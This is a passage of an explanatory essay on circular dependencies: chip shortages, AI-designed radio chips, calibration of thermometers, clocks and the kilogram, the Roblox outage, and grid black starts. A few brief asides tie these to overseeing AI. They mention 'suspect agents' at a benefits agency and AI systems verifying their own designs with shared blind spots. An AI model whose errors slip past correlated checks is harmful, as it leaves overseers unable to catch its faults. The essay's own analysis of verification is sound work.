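These figures do not show how much of the delay came from the loop. Much of it came from customers ordering more machines than ASML could build, which can happen in any industry. Lam's missing components probably included chips, but its machines also need valves, pumps and many other parts.

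ASML normally tests a machine at its own factory before shipping it. In what it called fast shipments, it did the final tests at the customer's site instead, which saved up to a month, according to Optics & Photonics News' *ASML Books Strong Q2 Gains and Record Orders*. ASML also upgraded customers' existing machines to increase their output. Wennink told analysts that a large industrial company, which he did not name, was buying old washing machines to salvage their chips.

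Another remedy is to give equipment makers priority for scarce chips. Chipmakers would lose little, because a lithography machine prints far more chips in its lifetime than it contains. The shortage eased from late 2022 as demand for phones and computers fell.

At worst, the loop delayed the industry's growth. It never came close to blocking production, because the existing machines kept running, and Wennink said customers were using them more heavily than ever. It would be a harder test if those machines stopped.

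### Starting again without chips

No one has ever had to rebuild the chip industry without chips. People have rebuilt small parts of it, though with modern help.

Hackaday's *Supersize your Intel 4004 by over 10 times* (2023) describes a copy of the 4004 that Klaus Scheffler spent about two years building. It is more than ten times the size of the original, has all 2,300 transistors, and runs software written for the 4004. The idea dated back to 2000, but working out a circuit diagram from the masks proved harder than it seemed, and the project relied on original drawings from Intel and Faggin. In *Intel's November 15, 1971 product announcement in Electronic News*, a programmer describes writing software in 2008 to check the diagrams for a giant 4004 intended for Intel's museum. The software extracted the circuit from the masks and compared it with the diagrams. Shima and Noyce had checked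 the original layout by eye.

The most advanced chips made at home are about as complex as simple chips of the 1960s. In 2021 Sam Zeloof, an American student, made chips with about 100 transistors in his parents' garage. He used second-hand equipment and ready-coated wafers, and printed the patterns with a modified digital projector, which contains a chip. Scheffler used factory-made transistors. Both projects show that individuals can still understand and reproduce early chip technology, but both relied on manufactured parts or equipment.

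Any account of a full restart is conjecture. A team would need very pure silicon, chemicals, good lenses, vacuum pumps and steady electricity, all of which the industry had before microprocessors. The team could draw a simple processor by hand, use it to control slightly better machines and repeat the process, much as Guix builds its software up from a 357-byte seed. The first time, about 60 years passed between the first integrated circuits and the first phones with chips made by EUV machines.

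A second attempt at developing chipmaking could skip the dead ends if the records survived, but people now need computers to read most of those records. Specialised suppliers also have much practical knowledge that nobody has written down, and such knowledge can fade within a few decades, as the Guix developers found. Restarting a power grid after a blackout is easier in one respect, because the engineers still have the power stations.

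Judging from this history, I think losing every chip would delay chipmaking by decades rather than block it permanently. A disaster is very unlikely to destroy every chip, though, because billions of working chips are in use around the world. Like the existing copies of the Haskell compiler, they let people rebuild without going back to the beginning.

### Chips that their designers cannot explain

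Engineers can usually explain the chips they design with all this machinery, but they can no longer explain some radio-frequency chips, which send and receive signals in phones, satellites and car radars. Engineers have long designed these chips by hand, a process that *AI-designed radio chips look like QR codes and beat human ones* (Toohey, 2026) calls a "dark art". Part of the work is shaping pieces of metal that steer and filter the signals, which engineers traditionally do by adjusting a familiar shape, such as a spiral.

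In a newer method called inverse design, engineers specify what the part should do, and a program fills a grid with tiny squares of metal until it finds a pattern that does it. The patterns look like QR codes. *Deep-learning enabled generalized inverse design of multi-port radio-frequency and sub-terahertz passives*, by Karahan, Liu and colleagues, describes a version developed at Princeton with machine learning. An ordinary commercial chip factory made the Princeton team's chips, according to a caption reproduced by MathWorks. Kaushik Sengupta, who worked on that project, now leads a government and industry effort to automate radio chip design, with a grant of nearly $10 million, according to Princeton University's *Princeton will lead U.S. effort to design better chips for wireless communication* (2025).

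*This Algorithmic Framework Is Discovering Novel Chip Designs Never Invented Before* (Gruet, 2026) describes a simpler program used by Vinay Chenna and Hossein Hashemi at the University of Southern California. The program starts from a readable shape and adds or removes one square of metal at a time, on up to seven layers. It simulates the circuit after each change and undoes the change if performance has not improved. Tower Semiconductor has manufactured the resulting chips, and the method cuts design time from between six months and a year to two weeks or less.

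Gruet reports that Chenna cannot yet explain why these shapes work, and neither can Hashemi, who has designed radio chips for nearly 30 years. Their program does not use machine learning, and anyone can follow its rules. The designs are hard to understand because the program can search among so many, about 10 to the power of 324 for a single part. Live Science's *'Beyond human intuition'* describes a similar experience among designers of chips that use light, who used the phrase in the title for parts that an AI algorithm produced.

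Engineers can still check these parts, because the laws of electromagnetism apply to any arrangement of metal. They simulate the layout, then make it and measure it. The measurement matters because the program used simulations to choose the layout, and may have picked one that looks good only because the simulation is wrong. *Simulator-Refined Diffusion for Radio-Frequency Inverse Design* (2026), which applies a related method to circuit boards, warns that its results are still subject to simulation error. It calls for expert review, manufacturing checks and physical tests before anyone uses the designs.

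Checking is enough for engineers who only want to use a part that works. But when a part fails, they have no established way to find out why (Zhou and Sengupta, 2026, *Can Language Models See the Circuit in Pixelated RFIC Passives?*). Researchers have tried two ways to regain some understanding.

The first way is to watch the part working. In *Deep-Learning-Based Pixelated Microwave Filter Design and Characterization using Electro-Optical Electric-Field Measurements*, Zhou, Bannister and colleagues (2026) studied a circuit-board filter meant to pass signals up to 7 GHz and suppress higher ones. An AI-assisted search had designed it on a grid of 13 by 13 squares. They moved a probe over the filter in half-square steps. The probe is mostly glass and contains a crystal that alters laser light according to the strength of the electric field.

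At frequencies the filter lets through, the field followed a continuous path from input to output, as it would along an ordinary transmission line. Near the cut-off, standing waves appeared, and at higher frequencies the energy stayed near the input. The researchers say this somewhat resembles a conventional type of filter, and they describe several details of their explanation as only likely. They understand this one part only partly, but they learned what they know by measurement, without having to ask an AI.

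Zhou and Sengupta instead gave the layouts to a language model, Claude Opus 5.5, as grids of text characters. They asked it to describe each one, without a calculator or simulator, as an equivalent circuit, which is a diagram of familiar components that should behave in the same way. An engineer can check such a diagram against the layout. The model correctly traced how the metal was connected in all 22 layouts. Its predictions had roughly the right shape but placed features about 16 per cent too low in frequency. It correctly estimated the intended frequency of only three of the eight layouts that the search program had designed.

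The model then received seven designs that had failed their specifications. It could change up to 12 squares in each and see the results of five simulations. All seven designs improved, and five met their specifications. In one, the model identified a large piece of metal connected only to ground and proposed changing two squares to connect it to the signal path instead. It predicted the signal loss would fall from 0.80 to 0.42 decibels, and the simulation gave 0.46.

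The model correctly predicted whether the loss would rise or fall for 21 of the 26 edits. These predictions are better evidence of understanding than the number of repairs, because Zhou and Sengupta did not test whether random changes would have done as well with the same number of simulations.

So AI can help people regain an understanding of something another program designed. Premise 3 of the argument does not hold here, because the language model did not design the parts, and people can test its explanations with a physics simulator or a probe. But these parts are small, and a few numbers specify most of what they have to do.

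*当 AI 开始设计芯片，错误将第一次被写进硅里* (2026), an opinion piece on the Chinese technology site 虎嗅网, argues that AI is fairly safe in chip design as long as its output has to pass fixed checks that it did not write. Verification takes up 60 to 70 per cent of the working time on a chip project, so companies have a strong reason to automate it as well. If closely related AI systems design and verify a chip, they may share blind spots. An AI told to save space might also remove a protective circuit that is needed only once in ten years, and the chip would still pass every ordinary test.

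AI agents already do much of the work of designing chips. *TACS-RF* (2026) describes an agent that operates the standard commercial programs for simulating and checking radio chips, cutting months of work to a few days. TechSpot's *AI agents design new CPU architecture that's over 4x more efficient* (2026) reports that in November 2026 the startup Architect Labs announced Frostbite, a processor that its agents designed largely on their own. The company deleted the agents' original 141-page specification after a first circuit design showed that many of the specification's numbers were physically impossible.

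People chose 25 programs for testing Frostbite and let the agents use ten of them to tune the design. Frostbite was 6.02 times as efficient as a simple conventional processor core on those ten programs, but only 3.83 times as efficient on the 15 the agents had not seen. Because the agents could not tune the design to those 15, people could use them to check it. All the power figures come from models, however, because nobody has manufactured the chip.

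## Measuring instruments that are calibrated by other instruments

Any measurement of Frostbite's real power use will be only as accurate as the meter, and people usually check a meter by comparing it with a better one.

Calibration is a chain of such comparisons. The maker of a kitchen scale adjusts it with a test weight. A laboratory has compared that weight with one of its own, which a national institute has compared with a more accurate one. The chain ends in a standard that defines the unit. From 1889 until 2019, the standard for mass was a metal cylinder that the International Bureau of Weights and Measures (BIPM) kept in a vault near Paris. Kubarych and Abbott describe the American chain, which ran through K20, a platinum-iridium copy that the national standards institute periodically sent to the BIPM for recalibration. Each link adds some uncertainty, so a scale can't be more accurate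 than the weights above it in the chain.

Most instruments are calibrated against better ones, which causes no trouble. The dependence becomes circular with the best instrument, because people have no better one to compare it with. Whoever made the first good thermometer had no good thermometer to test it with. If a standard changes, everything calibrated from it will be wrong in the same way.

### Testing a thermometer without knowing the temperature

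In *Inventing Temperature* (2004), the philosopher Hasok Chang describes how scientists learned to measure heat. He calls their difficulty the problem of nomic measurement, meaning measurement that relies on a law of nature. NYU's *Inventing Temperature*, a set of lecture slides on the book, breaks the problem into four steps. For a mercury thermometer they are:

1. People want to measure temperature, but they can't observe it directly.
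2. They therefore infer it from something they can see, the height of a column of mercury.
3. To do this they need a law that relates the height to the temperature.
4. To test the law they would have to know the temperature already.

Epistemologists have a similar worry about using any source of belief to show that the same source is reliable.

In practice, thermometers filled with different liquids disagreed. Suppose an instrument maker marks each one 0 in melting ice and 100 in boiling water, then divides the space between into equal degrees. The thermometers will agree only at 0 and 100. When the mercury thermometer reads 50, the alcohol one reads 44 and the water one reads 26.

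In 1772, Jean-André De Luc tried to find out which liquid makes the most accurate thermometer by mixing hot and cold water in known amounts and calculating what the temperature should be. His scale had 80 degrees between freezing and boiling. When the calculated temperature was 40, mercury read 38.6, alcohol 33.7 and water 19.2. He concluded that nature had given us mercury for making thermometers. But his calculation assumed that water needs the same amount of heat to warm by one degree whether it is hot or cold. René-Just Haüy's theory of heat implied that the mixtures were cooler than De Luc had calculated, and John Dalton's implied that they were hotter. Finding out who was right would have required measuring how much heat water takes up at different temperatures, which itself requires a thermometer.

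In the 1840s the French physicist Victor Regnault found a test of thermometers that did not depend on any theory of heat. He reasoned that if a type of thermometer is accurate, all thermometers of that type must at least agree with each other. He called this comparability. Mercury thermometers failed the test because different kinds of glass expand by different amounts when heated.

| Air thermometer (°C) | Mercury in crystal glass | Mercury in ordinary glass |
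|---|---|---|
| 100 | 100.00 | 100.00 |
| 200 | 201.25 | 199.70 |
| 300 | 305.72 | 301.08 |
| 350 | 360.50 | 354.00 |

Air thermometers passed Regnault's test of whether instruments of the same type agree with each other. He filled two of them with air at different densities, and their readings never differed by more than 0.3 degrees up to about 340°C. A thermometer he filled with another gas read almost 3 degrees lower than the air thermometer at around 320°C.

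Regnault's test can rule out a thermometer but can't show that one is right, because two types might each pass and still disagree with each other. Mapping Ignorance's *How scientists made temperature measurable* adds that Regnault could always have varied something else, so at some point he had to judge that the agreement was good enough. He only had to assume that an object has one temperature at a time, so he could check thermometers without understanding what they measured.

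His method was also slightly circular, because some of the air in his thermometers sat in thin connecting tubes, and he measured its temperature with mercury thermometers, the type he had just discredited. Chang thinks this was legitimate. The tubes held little air and stayed fairly cool, and mercury thermometers agree well at low temperatures. The test also depended only on whether the final readings matched. So people can use a faulty tool to test a better one, as long as the fault hardly affects the result. By the same reasoning, the clerks at the benefits agency could let the suspect agents fetch old claims from storage, because misreading a clause would not alter the original documents. The clerks would still have to choose the sample and work out the amounts themselves.

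### Improving a standard by using it

Chang calls the general process epistemic iteration. People start from a body of knowledge they know to be imperfect, use it to produce something better, and start again from that. NYU's slides on the later chapters give an example from Daniel Gabriel Fahrenheit, who wanted to measure the temperature of a mixture of liquids but found that the vessel warmed or cooled it. He could prevent this by first bringing the vessel to the mixture's temperature, but that was the temperature he was trying to measure.

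Chang's solution is to start with the vessel halfway between the temperatures of the two liquids, measure the mixture, set the vessel to that reading and repeat. Suppose someone mixes three cups of water at 20°C with one at 100°C, which would give 40°C if the vessel had no effect. The vessel takes a fifth as much heat as the water to warm by one degree. If it starts at 60°C, the mixture comes out at 43.3°C, and the next two attempts give 40.6°C and 40.1°C. The first guess was off by 20 degrees, but after three rounds the result is off by only 0.1. However, if the thermometer reads 2 degrees high, the readings will still converge, but on 42°C.

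Sometimes the process corrects the tool it began with. Chang can see well enough through his scratched glasses to notice the scratches. People accepted the first thermoscopes, which show whether something is warmer or cooler without giving a number, because they roughly agreed with how warm things felt. People then trusted the thermoscope over their skin when the two disagreed. A cave feels warmer in winter than in summer, but a thermoscope shows the opposite.

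This can fail. The slides compare it to Newton's method, which improves a guess at an equation's solution step by step but can move further from the solution if the first guess is bad. Chang also doesn't think anyone can judge progress by closeness to the truth, since nobody can look up the true temperature. He relies on signs such as consistency and successful prediction.

Isaac (2019), in *Epistemic Loops and Measurement Realism*, accepts this history but thinks measurements can tell us more. In the early twentieth century, physicists measured Avogadro's number, the number of particles in a standard amount of a substance, in several unrelated ways. Jean Perrin studied the jiggling of tiny grains in a liquid. Robert Millikan used electrically charged oil drops, and for him such jiggling was a nuisance. Their results were similar, although their methods relied on different assumptions. Isaac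 concludes that the number reflects something stable in the world. That seems right, and their agreement is better evidence than Regnault had from two air thermometers, which would share any fault that comes from using air.

An independent method of this kind also avoids simpler cases of circular reasoning. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Measurement in Science* discusses someone who uses a mercury thermometer to test whether things expand when heated, even though the thermometer only works if mercury expands when heated. The experimenter can calibrate the mercury thermometer against a gas thermometer, which holds the gas at a constant volume and measures its pressure.

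Even weak methods can support one another. Josiah Wedgwood measured the heat of kilns by how much pieces of clay shrank. His critics preferred other methods, such as timing how long a hot object took to cool. According to Chang, as NYU quotes him, none of these other methods was better founded than Wedgwood's, and their main strength was that they agreed with each other.

The circularity delayed accurate thermometry but didn't prevent it. Regnault published his results 75 years after De Luc, and scientists used thermometers throughout that time.

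### Three plates that must all be flat

Joseph Whitworth, a nineteenth-century engineer, needed metal plates flat enough to serve as references for making machines. To compare two plates, he coated one with pigment and laid the other on top. The pigment marked the high spots, which he scraped down until the plates touched all over. But two plates can fit together perfectly without being flat if one bulges by as much as the other is hollow.

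In an account reproduced by Grace's Guide, Whitworth says he solved this by adjusting a third plate to fit both of the others. Science Museum Group's *Two Whitworth surface plates 6" x 4" in box* notes that he was following an earlier engineer, Maudslay. Let *a*, *b* and *c* be the height of the bulge on each plate, with a hollow counting as negative. Two plates fit if their bulges cancel out, so all three pairs fit only if:

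- *a* + *b* = 0
- *a* + *c* = 0
- *b* + *c* = 0

The equations containing *a* make *b* and *c* equal. Two equal numbers can add up to zero only if both are zero, and then *a* is zero too.

A workshop can make a set of three flat plates without having a flat plate to start from. *The testing of plane surfaces*, a 1912 Royal Society paper, calls this the only way of originating a true plane, and says that the workshop can use any one of the three to make more. That plate is then a seed, much like the 357-byte program that Guix starts from. *Instructions For Originating Straight Edges And Trial Plates*, in the old workshop manual *Turning and Mechanical Manipulation*, begins with three pieces of mahogany, from which workers can make a straight-edge without outside help.

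If all three plates have the same slight twist, like a propeller blade, every pair will still fit when the worker lines up the edges. Giving one plate a quarter turn exposes the twist, because its high corners then meet the other plate's high corners.

### Three clocks, none of them perfect

A laboratory can measure a clock only by comparing it with another clock. If the difference between them wanders, the comparison doesn't show which clock is at fault. With three clocks, the laboratory can work out how much each one wanders.

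Variance is a measure of how widely a clock's errors scatter. If the errors of two clocks are unrelated, the variance of the difference between them is the sum of their separate variances. Suppose a laboratory compares clocks A, B and C and gets 5 for the pair AB, 10 for AC and 13 for BC. Adding AB and AC counts A twice and the other two clocks once each. Subtracting BC therefore leaves twice the variance of A:

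- A = (5 + 10 − 13) / 2 = 1
- B = (5 + 13 − 10) / 2 = 4
- C = (10 + 13 − 5) / 2 = 9

Each clock's typical error is the square root of its variance, so if the laboratory records errors in nanoseconds, the clocks are typically off by 1, 2 and 3 nanoseconds.

Gray and Allan, in *A Method for Estimating the Frequency Stability of an Individual Oscillator*, tested their method on eight simulated atomic clocks so that they could compare its estimates with the true values. Using only the differences between pairs of clocks over 800 days, they closely estimated the stability of one clock, even though it was about ten times steadier over a day than the rest. But noisy clocks make the estimate less certain, and for a very steady clock the method can occasionally give a negative variance, which is impossible.

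### Errors that the clocks share

The calculation assumes that the clocks go wrong independently. Suppose all three are in the same room, and changes in temperature speed them up or slow them down by the same amount. This error cancels out of every comparison, so the laboratory gets the same three numbers and the same answer as before. The table gives the results for this and other kinds of shared error.

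| Error the clocks share | AB, AC, BC | Method's answer for A, B, C | True variances of A, B, C |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5, 10, 13 | 1, 4, 9 | 1, 4, 9 |
| A, B and C share an error of variance 16 | 5, 10, 13 | 1, 4, 9 | 17, 20, 25 |
| B and C share an error of variance 4 | 9, 14, 13 | 5, 4, 9 | 1, 8, 13 |
| A has an error of variance 4, and C has the same error doubled | 9, 14, 29 | −3, 12, 17 | 5, 4, 25 |

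If all three clocks share the error, the laboratory estimates A's variance as 1 when it is really 17. More data would not help, because the error does not appear in any of the differences.

If B and C share the error but A does not, the method attributes the error to A and rates it worse than B, even though A is by far the best clock. Something similar could happen at the benefits agency if managers compared two copies of the same model with one clerk. The copies would agree about the shared custody clause, and the clerk would look unreliable.

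The negative variance in the last row is more useful because it at least gives the laboratory a sign that something is wrong, although random noise can also produce a negative variance.

This happens to real clocks. *Characterization of frequency standard instability by estimation of their covariance matrix* reports correlated errors that came mainly from the clocks' surroundings. Jim (2022), a contributor to an electronics mailing list, noticed the effect when the ceiling fan in his laboratory switched on and off. *Estimating the stability of N clocks with correlations* (2000) extends the method to allow for correlated errors and applies it to clocks at the US Naval Observatory. Still, no calculation based only on differences between clocks can reveal an error that they all share equally. To detect such an error, the laboratory needs a clock that doesn't have it, perhaps one of another type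 or in another building, much as Wheeler suggested checking a compiler with one from an unrelated organisation.

World time could have the same problem. It is a weighted average of atomic clocks in many laboratories, and, as Isaac explains, clocks that agreed with past averages get more weight. A large group of clocks that drifted together would therefore gain influence. But laboratories also have more elaborate caesium clocks, which measure the second from its definition. These are too complex to run continuously, so laboratories use them to calibrate the ordinary ones.

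### The cylinder that was always one kilogram

A platinum-iridium cylinder once defined the kilogram. Officials chose it in 1883 because its mass matched that of an older platinum cylinder (Davis, 2003, *The SI unit of mass*). In 1939 the BIPM found that the older cylinder had lost about 0.43 mg over the previous 58 years.

Nobody could make the same discovery about the new cylinder, because a kilogram was defined as whatever mass that cylinder had. If someone had scraped a milligram off it, its mass would still have been exactly one kilogram, and the official mass of everything else would have increased slightly.

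People could still compare the cylinder with its copies. The BIPM kept six official copies in the same safe, and most gained about 50 micrograms relative to the cylinder in 100 years, roughly the mass of a grain of salt. Of 27 other copies, 22 also seemed to have gained mass. Nobody could tell from these comparisons whether the copies had gained mass or the cylinder had lost it, and nobody had a plausible explanation for either. Davis adds that the whole set might have been drifting together.

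The BIPM's working standards did drift together. In 1992 the BIPM locked the cylinder away to protect it from wear and used the working standards to calibrate other countries' weights. Staff compared these standards with each other and corrected any that seemed to have changed. When they took the cylinder out again in 2014, they found that every working standard had lost mass, by between 18 and 88 µg. Stock (2015), in *Calibration campaign in anticipation of the kg redefinition*, says that the BIPM had noticed the standards drifting apart but had missed the drift they shared. As a result, its calibrations were off by 35 µg. The most-used standards had lost the most mass, so the likely cause was wear.

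The error had grown unnoticed over 22 years but did little practical harm, because even the best national laboratories claimed an uncertainty of 28 µg or more when calibrating one-kilogram weights. The BIPM's supervising committee, CIPM (2015), noted that the BIPM would update its certificates issued from 2003 to 2013. The cylinder could reveal the drift because it had been in a safe while the working standards were wearing down. The six official copies stored with it had changed by only 1 µg on average since the previous comparison.

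The BIPM now divides its 12 working standards into three groups (Stock and Davidson, 2026, *Report on the Calculation of the CCM Consensus Value for the Kilogram*). Staff use six throughout the year, three once a year and three once every five years. Wear should now show up as a difference between the groups, because the standards no longer wear equally.

### Two other routes to the kilogram

To find out whether the cylinder itself had changed, scientists needed a way to measure mass without a reference weight. They developed two.

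A Kibble balance weighs an object against the magnetic force on a coil of wire. The two forces balance when *mg* = *BLI*, where *m* is the object's mass, *g* is the acceleration due to gravity, *B* is the strength of the magnetic field, *L* is the length of the wire and *I* is the current. *B* and *L* are hard to measure accurately. So the operators also move the coil through the field at a speed *v* and measure the voltage this produces, *V* = *BLv*. Combining the two equations removes *B* and *L*:

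*m* = *VI* / *gv*

The operators measure the voltage and current using quantum effects that depend on the Planck constant, which has a fixed value, so they can use that constant to determine a mass.

The other method uses a nearly perfect sphere of very pure silicon. Scientists measure the sphere's volume and use X-rays to find the spacing between its atoms, then calculate how many atoms it contains. They multiply that number by the mass of one atom, which they also work out from the Planck constant. The two methods have little equipment in common, so the same error is unlikely to affect both.

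At first, these routes depended on the cylinder. To keep the kilogram the same size, laboratories measured the Planck constant using weights calibrated from the cylinder, and planned to fix the constant's value afterwards. The BIPM's 35 µg error had affected some of those measurements, and the CIPM recommended correcting them. This was a kind of epistemic iteration, in which scientists used the old standard to build its replacement.

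In 2013 the BIPM's advisers asked for at least three independent experiments that covered both methods and gave consistent results, each with an uncertainty of no more than 50 µg per kilogram. By 2017 there were eight results, but some differed by as much as four times their stated uncertainty. Even so, the kilogram was redefined on 20 May 2019 using a fixed value of the Planck constant. Until the experiments agree better, national laboratories use a consensus value based on all of them.

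*Realization of the kilogram* (Stock, Conceição and colleagues, 2026) describes the latest comparison among ten institutes. Six used Kibble balances, three used silicon spheres and one used a related device called a joule balance. The averages from this comparison and the two before it put the old cylinder about 15 µg below a kilogram. BIPM's *Third Consensus Value of the Kilogram to be Implemented* (2025) explains that the rules limit each change in the consensus value to 5 µg, so the official figure became 12 µg below a kilogram on 1 March 2026. The uncertainty is 20 µg, so the cylinder's mass may still be exactly one kilogram, but scientists can now measure this.

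Metrologists probably can't find out what happened to the cylinder earlier, because nobody in 1889 could have measured it against the Planck constant, which physicists did not yet know about. Without that measurement, there is no way to tell whether the cylinder lost 50 µg over the following century or its copies gained it, so the loop has prevented recovery on that one question.

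## Outages in which recovery needed the system that had failed

Software companies use monitoring tools to record how busy each computer is and how quickly each program responds. Engineers usually look at these figures first when something breaks. On 28 October 2021, the online gaming platform Roblox began to fail, and some of its most important monitoring tools failed with it. Roblox had about 50 million daily users, and it took three days to restore access for all of them.

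### A directory that everything depended on

Roblox published a detailed account of the outage about two and a half months later. The company ran hundreds of internal services on more than 18,000 servers. A scheduling program called Nomad assigned the services to servers, so a service's address could change at any time. Services found each other by looking up current addresses in Consul, a program made by HashiCorp. Consul also tracks which services are healthy and stores small pieces of shared data.

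Ten machines ran Consul. Five held the official copy of its data, and one of those five, the leader, copied every change to the others. The remaining five held read-only copies to help answer requests. Nomad depended on Consul, and so did Vault, which stored the passwords programs used to identify themselves. If Consul slowed down, programs lost contact with each other and Roblox could not start new ones.

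Some of the monitoring tools that the engineers needed to find out what was wrong with Consul also depended on Consul to work. Roblox does not describe the connection in detail, but a monitoring tool typically needs the directory for the same reason as any other program, to find what it monitors.

### Four wrong explanations in two days

The first signs of trouble came at 13:37 Pacific time on 28 October, when Vault slowed down and one Consul machine became unusually busy. Consul normally saved a change in less than 300 milliseconds, but now took about two seconds. Roblox had so many servers that hardware faults were common, so the engineers suspected a slow machine and replaced it, but this did not help. At 16:35 the number of players fell to half its normal level, and soon the whole platform was down.

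The engineers then wondered whether Roblox had outgrown the machines that ran Consul. They began moving Consul to new machines with 128 processor cores each, twice as many as before. By 19:00 they had moved most of it, but saving a change still took about two seconds.

At 02:00 on 29 October the team, which now included HashiCorp staff, shut Consul down completely and reset it to a copy saved a few hours earlier. They blocked other programs from contacting it until it was running again. Consul looked healthy at first, but slowed again once they removed the block. No players were online, so all the demand came from Roblox's own programs. Thousands of them may have been overwhelming Consul by reconnecting at once.

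To test this third explanation, the team spent hours turning off every non-essential use of Consul. They cut services that normally ran in hundreds of copies to fewer than ten, and reduced health checks from once a minute to once every ten minutes. At 16:00 they tried to restart the platform. By 02:00 on 30 October Consul was failing again, under a much lighter load than before.

So far, all the explanations had been about Consul's hardware or the demands other programs made on it. After 36 hours, the team started to examine what Consul itself was doing. They read its debug logs, which are detailed notes a program writes about its own work, and figures from each machine's operating system. The engineers could get both directly from the machines without a working Consul, and they could read them without AI, unlike the investigators of OpenAI's agents in 2026.

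The logs showed that changes were waiting a long time for a resource that several parts of Consul shared. More processor cores can make such waits longer, so the team moved Consul back to 64-core machines, but that did not help either.

### What the processors were doing

Engineers made the breakthrough by profiling the processors, which means checking many times a second which piece of code each one is running. They found that the Consul machines were spending most of their time waiting for access to shared resources in the code for a feature called streaming.

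Streaming was supposed to reduce the resources needed to send out changes to the directory. Roblox had been introducing it for months without trouble. On 27 October, the day before the outage, engineers had enabled it on the service that directs traffic and increased the number of machines running that service by 50 per cent. Everything worked for a day, so the connection was not obvious. The team now turned streaming off everywhere. By 15:51 on 30 October, about 50 hours after the first signs of trouble, Consul was saving changes in 300 milliseconds again.

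HashiCorp explained that streaming used fewer internal channels than the older method. When very many reads and writes arrived together, they had to queue for a single channel. The design of the 128-core machines made the queue worse, so the team's second remedy may have done harm. HashiCorp had tested streaming at a similar scale, but not with so many connections and such rapid changes together.

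Some machines were still slow whenever they became leader, because of another fault in Consul that nobody understood at the time. The team stopped those machines from staying leader and continued restoring the service. Days later, HashiCorp found the cause in BoltDB, the software that Consul used to store its record of recent changes. When BoltDB deletes old entries, it keeps a list of the free space instead of shrinking the file. The list had grown to 7.8 MB, and BoltDB rewrote all of it whenever Consul added an entry, even one of 16 kB or less, so Consul was writing nearly 500 times as much data as it needed to.

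Restarting the platform took another 25 hours. Roblox first had to rebuild its caches, which are temporary stores of frequently used data that normally handle a billion requests a second. Its tool for setting them up was designed to adjust running caches, not to start them from nothing. The reset had probably also left Consul with wrong information about the caches, and Nomad kept assigning work to a broken machine that it listed as empty.

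The caches were ready at 05:00 on 31 October. Five hours later Roblox began letting players in, raising the share by about 10 per cent at a time so that a sudden rush would not bring the platform down again. Everyone had access by 16:45. Roblox says the outage lasted 73 hours, apparently counting from when players began to lose access.

### How much of the delay came from the loop

Roblox lost its monitoring tools because they relied on the systems that had failed. It concluded that this "severely hampered the triage process", meaning the work of finding out what was wrong and what to fix first, but did not estimate how many hours it added to the outage. The loss of monitoring can't explain the 25 hours that Roblox needed to restart everything after the breakthrough, and it probably explains only part of the 50 hours before that.

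The engineers could see throughout the outage that Consul was saving changes too slowly. Even with the missing tools, they might not have learned why, because Roblox later had to extend its monitoring to get better information about Consul and BoltDB. The team began looking closely at Consul's internal workings only after 36 hours, and then found the problem with streaming in about 14 hours. If they had started this closer look on the first evening, the outage might have been more than a day shorter, though this is easier to say in hindsight. They could also have ended much of the trouble without understanding it, by undoing the change they had made the day before the outage.

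The loop delayed recovery but did not block it. The engineers could get information directly from the machines, and the company that made Consul helped them. An organisation whose AI agents had written all its software could still get information from its machines, but it might not have an outside developer to help.

Roblox has since changed its monitoring tools so that they no longer depend on the systems they monitor. It also moved some critical services to separate Consul clusters, began expanding into a second data centre and redesigned how it starts its caches from nothing. It planned to turn streaming back on once it had tested a new version.

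### Engineers locked out by the failure

At two other companies, the failure also cut engineers off from the equipment they needed to repair. On 4 October 2021, a faulty maintenance command disconnected Facebook's data centres from each other and from the internet. It also disabled the tools engineers would have used to fix the problem remotely, so they had to travel to the data centres and get through physical security. Facebook was down for about six hours. In July 2022, the Canadian telecoms company Rogers lost its core network after a configuration change. Staff managed the equipment through that same network, and many also relied on Rogers for their phones, so they struggled to reach the error logs and each other. Most customers had no service for about 26 hours. The loss of access delayed both recoveries, but some of the downtime would have happened anyway.

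### Restarting a power grid from nothing

Most large power stations need electricity to start, according to a study by the US energy regulator FERC, reported by the American Public Power Association. Pumps, fans and fuel-handling equipment have to run before the station can generate anything. The station normally gets this electricity from the grid, but after a total blackout the grid has no electricity until a station starts.

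Grid operators therefore keep some stations that can start by themselves, usually hydroelectric stations or gas turbines. Using them to bring back a dead grid is called a black start. The US Department of Energy (2019) describes the main steps, which begin at one station and work outwards:

1. A battery or small diesel generator powers the station's controls. Hydroelectric stations need very little power at this point, because falling water turns the turbine.
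2. Staff bring the turbine up to speed and use its electricity to start the rest of the station.
3. The station sends power to its transformers and the nearest transmission lines.
4. Grid operators connect a series of lines into a "cranking path" that leads to a station that can't start by itself.
5. The second station starts, and the two together can start others.

A black-start station is a seed, like Guix's 357-byte program. Unlike software developers, who can take as long as they like over each step, grid operators have to keep supply and demand balanced every second. They reconnect customers gradually because each new group slows the generators and lowers the grid's frequency. *Frequency Nadir-Constrained Power System Restoration Planning with Energy Storage* (2026) describes this as a trade-off between speed and reliability.

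A standard formula gives the rate at which frequency begins to fall, before the generators have had time to increase their output:

rate = *f* × *P* / (2 × *H* × *S*)

Here *f* is the normal frequency, which is 50 Hz in Europe, *P* is the added demand and *S* is the capacity of the running generators. *H* is the number of seconds for which the energy stored in their spinning parts could supply their full output. Suppose the only station running has a capacity of 100 MW and an *H* of 4 seconds, and operators reconnect a town that needs 20 MW. The frequency starts to fall by 1.25 Hz per second. If it kept falling at that rate, it would take 0.8 seconds to reach 49 Hz, the level at which European grids start cutting customers off automatically. If 25,000 MW of similar generators were running, connecting the same town would lower the frequency by only 0.005 Hz per second.

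Operators can save time by dividing the grid into separate areas, called islands, and restarting them in parallel. *Parallel Power System Restoration* (2022) explains that this makes better use of the few stations that can start without power from the grid. Before joining two islands, operators have to match their voltages and frequencies.

This plan depends on the black-start stations working when operators need them. Some were unavailable during a severe winter storm in Texas in 2021. A storm that can bring down the grid may therefore also disable the stations that are supposed to restart it. Operators may also lose the computers they use to monitor and control the grid. FERC (2017) studied which restoration steps would be difficult without those computers, and how operators could train for losing them.

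### Spain and Portugal, April 2025

At 12:33 on 28 April 2025, mainland Spain and Portugal lost all power. The blackout affected about 60 million people, according to *Blackout and System Restoration on the Iberian Peninsula* (Linnert, Burlakin and colleagues, 2025). But France still had electricity, and the lines across the border gave the Spanish operator, Red Eléctrica, a way to restart its grid that did not depend on the failed system.

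Red Eléctrica (2025) reports that Hernani, near the French border, was the first substation to get power back, ten minutes after the blackout. France later supplied up to 2 GW and Morocco 900 MW. Meanwhile, hydroelectric stations in Spain and Portugal carried out black starts, according to Balkan Green Energy News. Some first attempts failed and some lines kept disconnecting, but Power Peak Digest reports that Spain had eight electrical islands running by mid-afternoon. The table combines times from four sources.

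| Spanish time | Time since the blackout | Stage of recovery |
|---|---|---|
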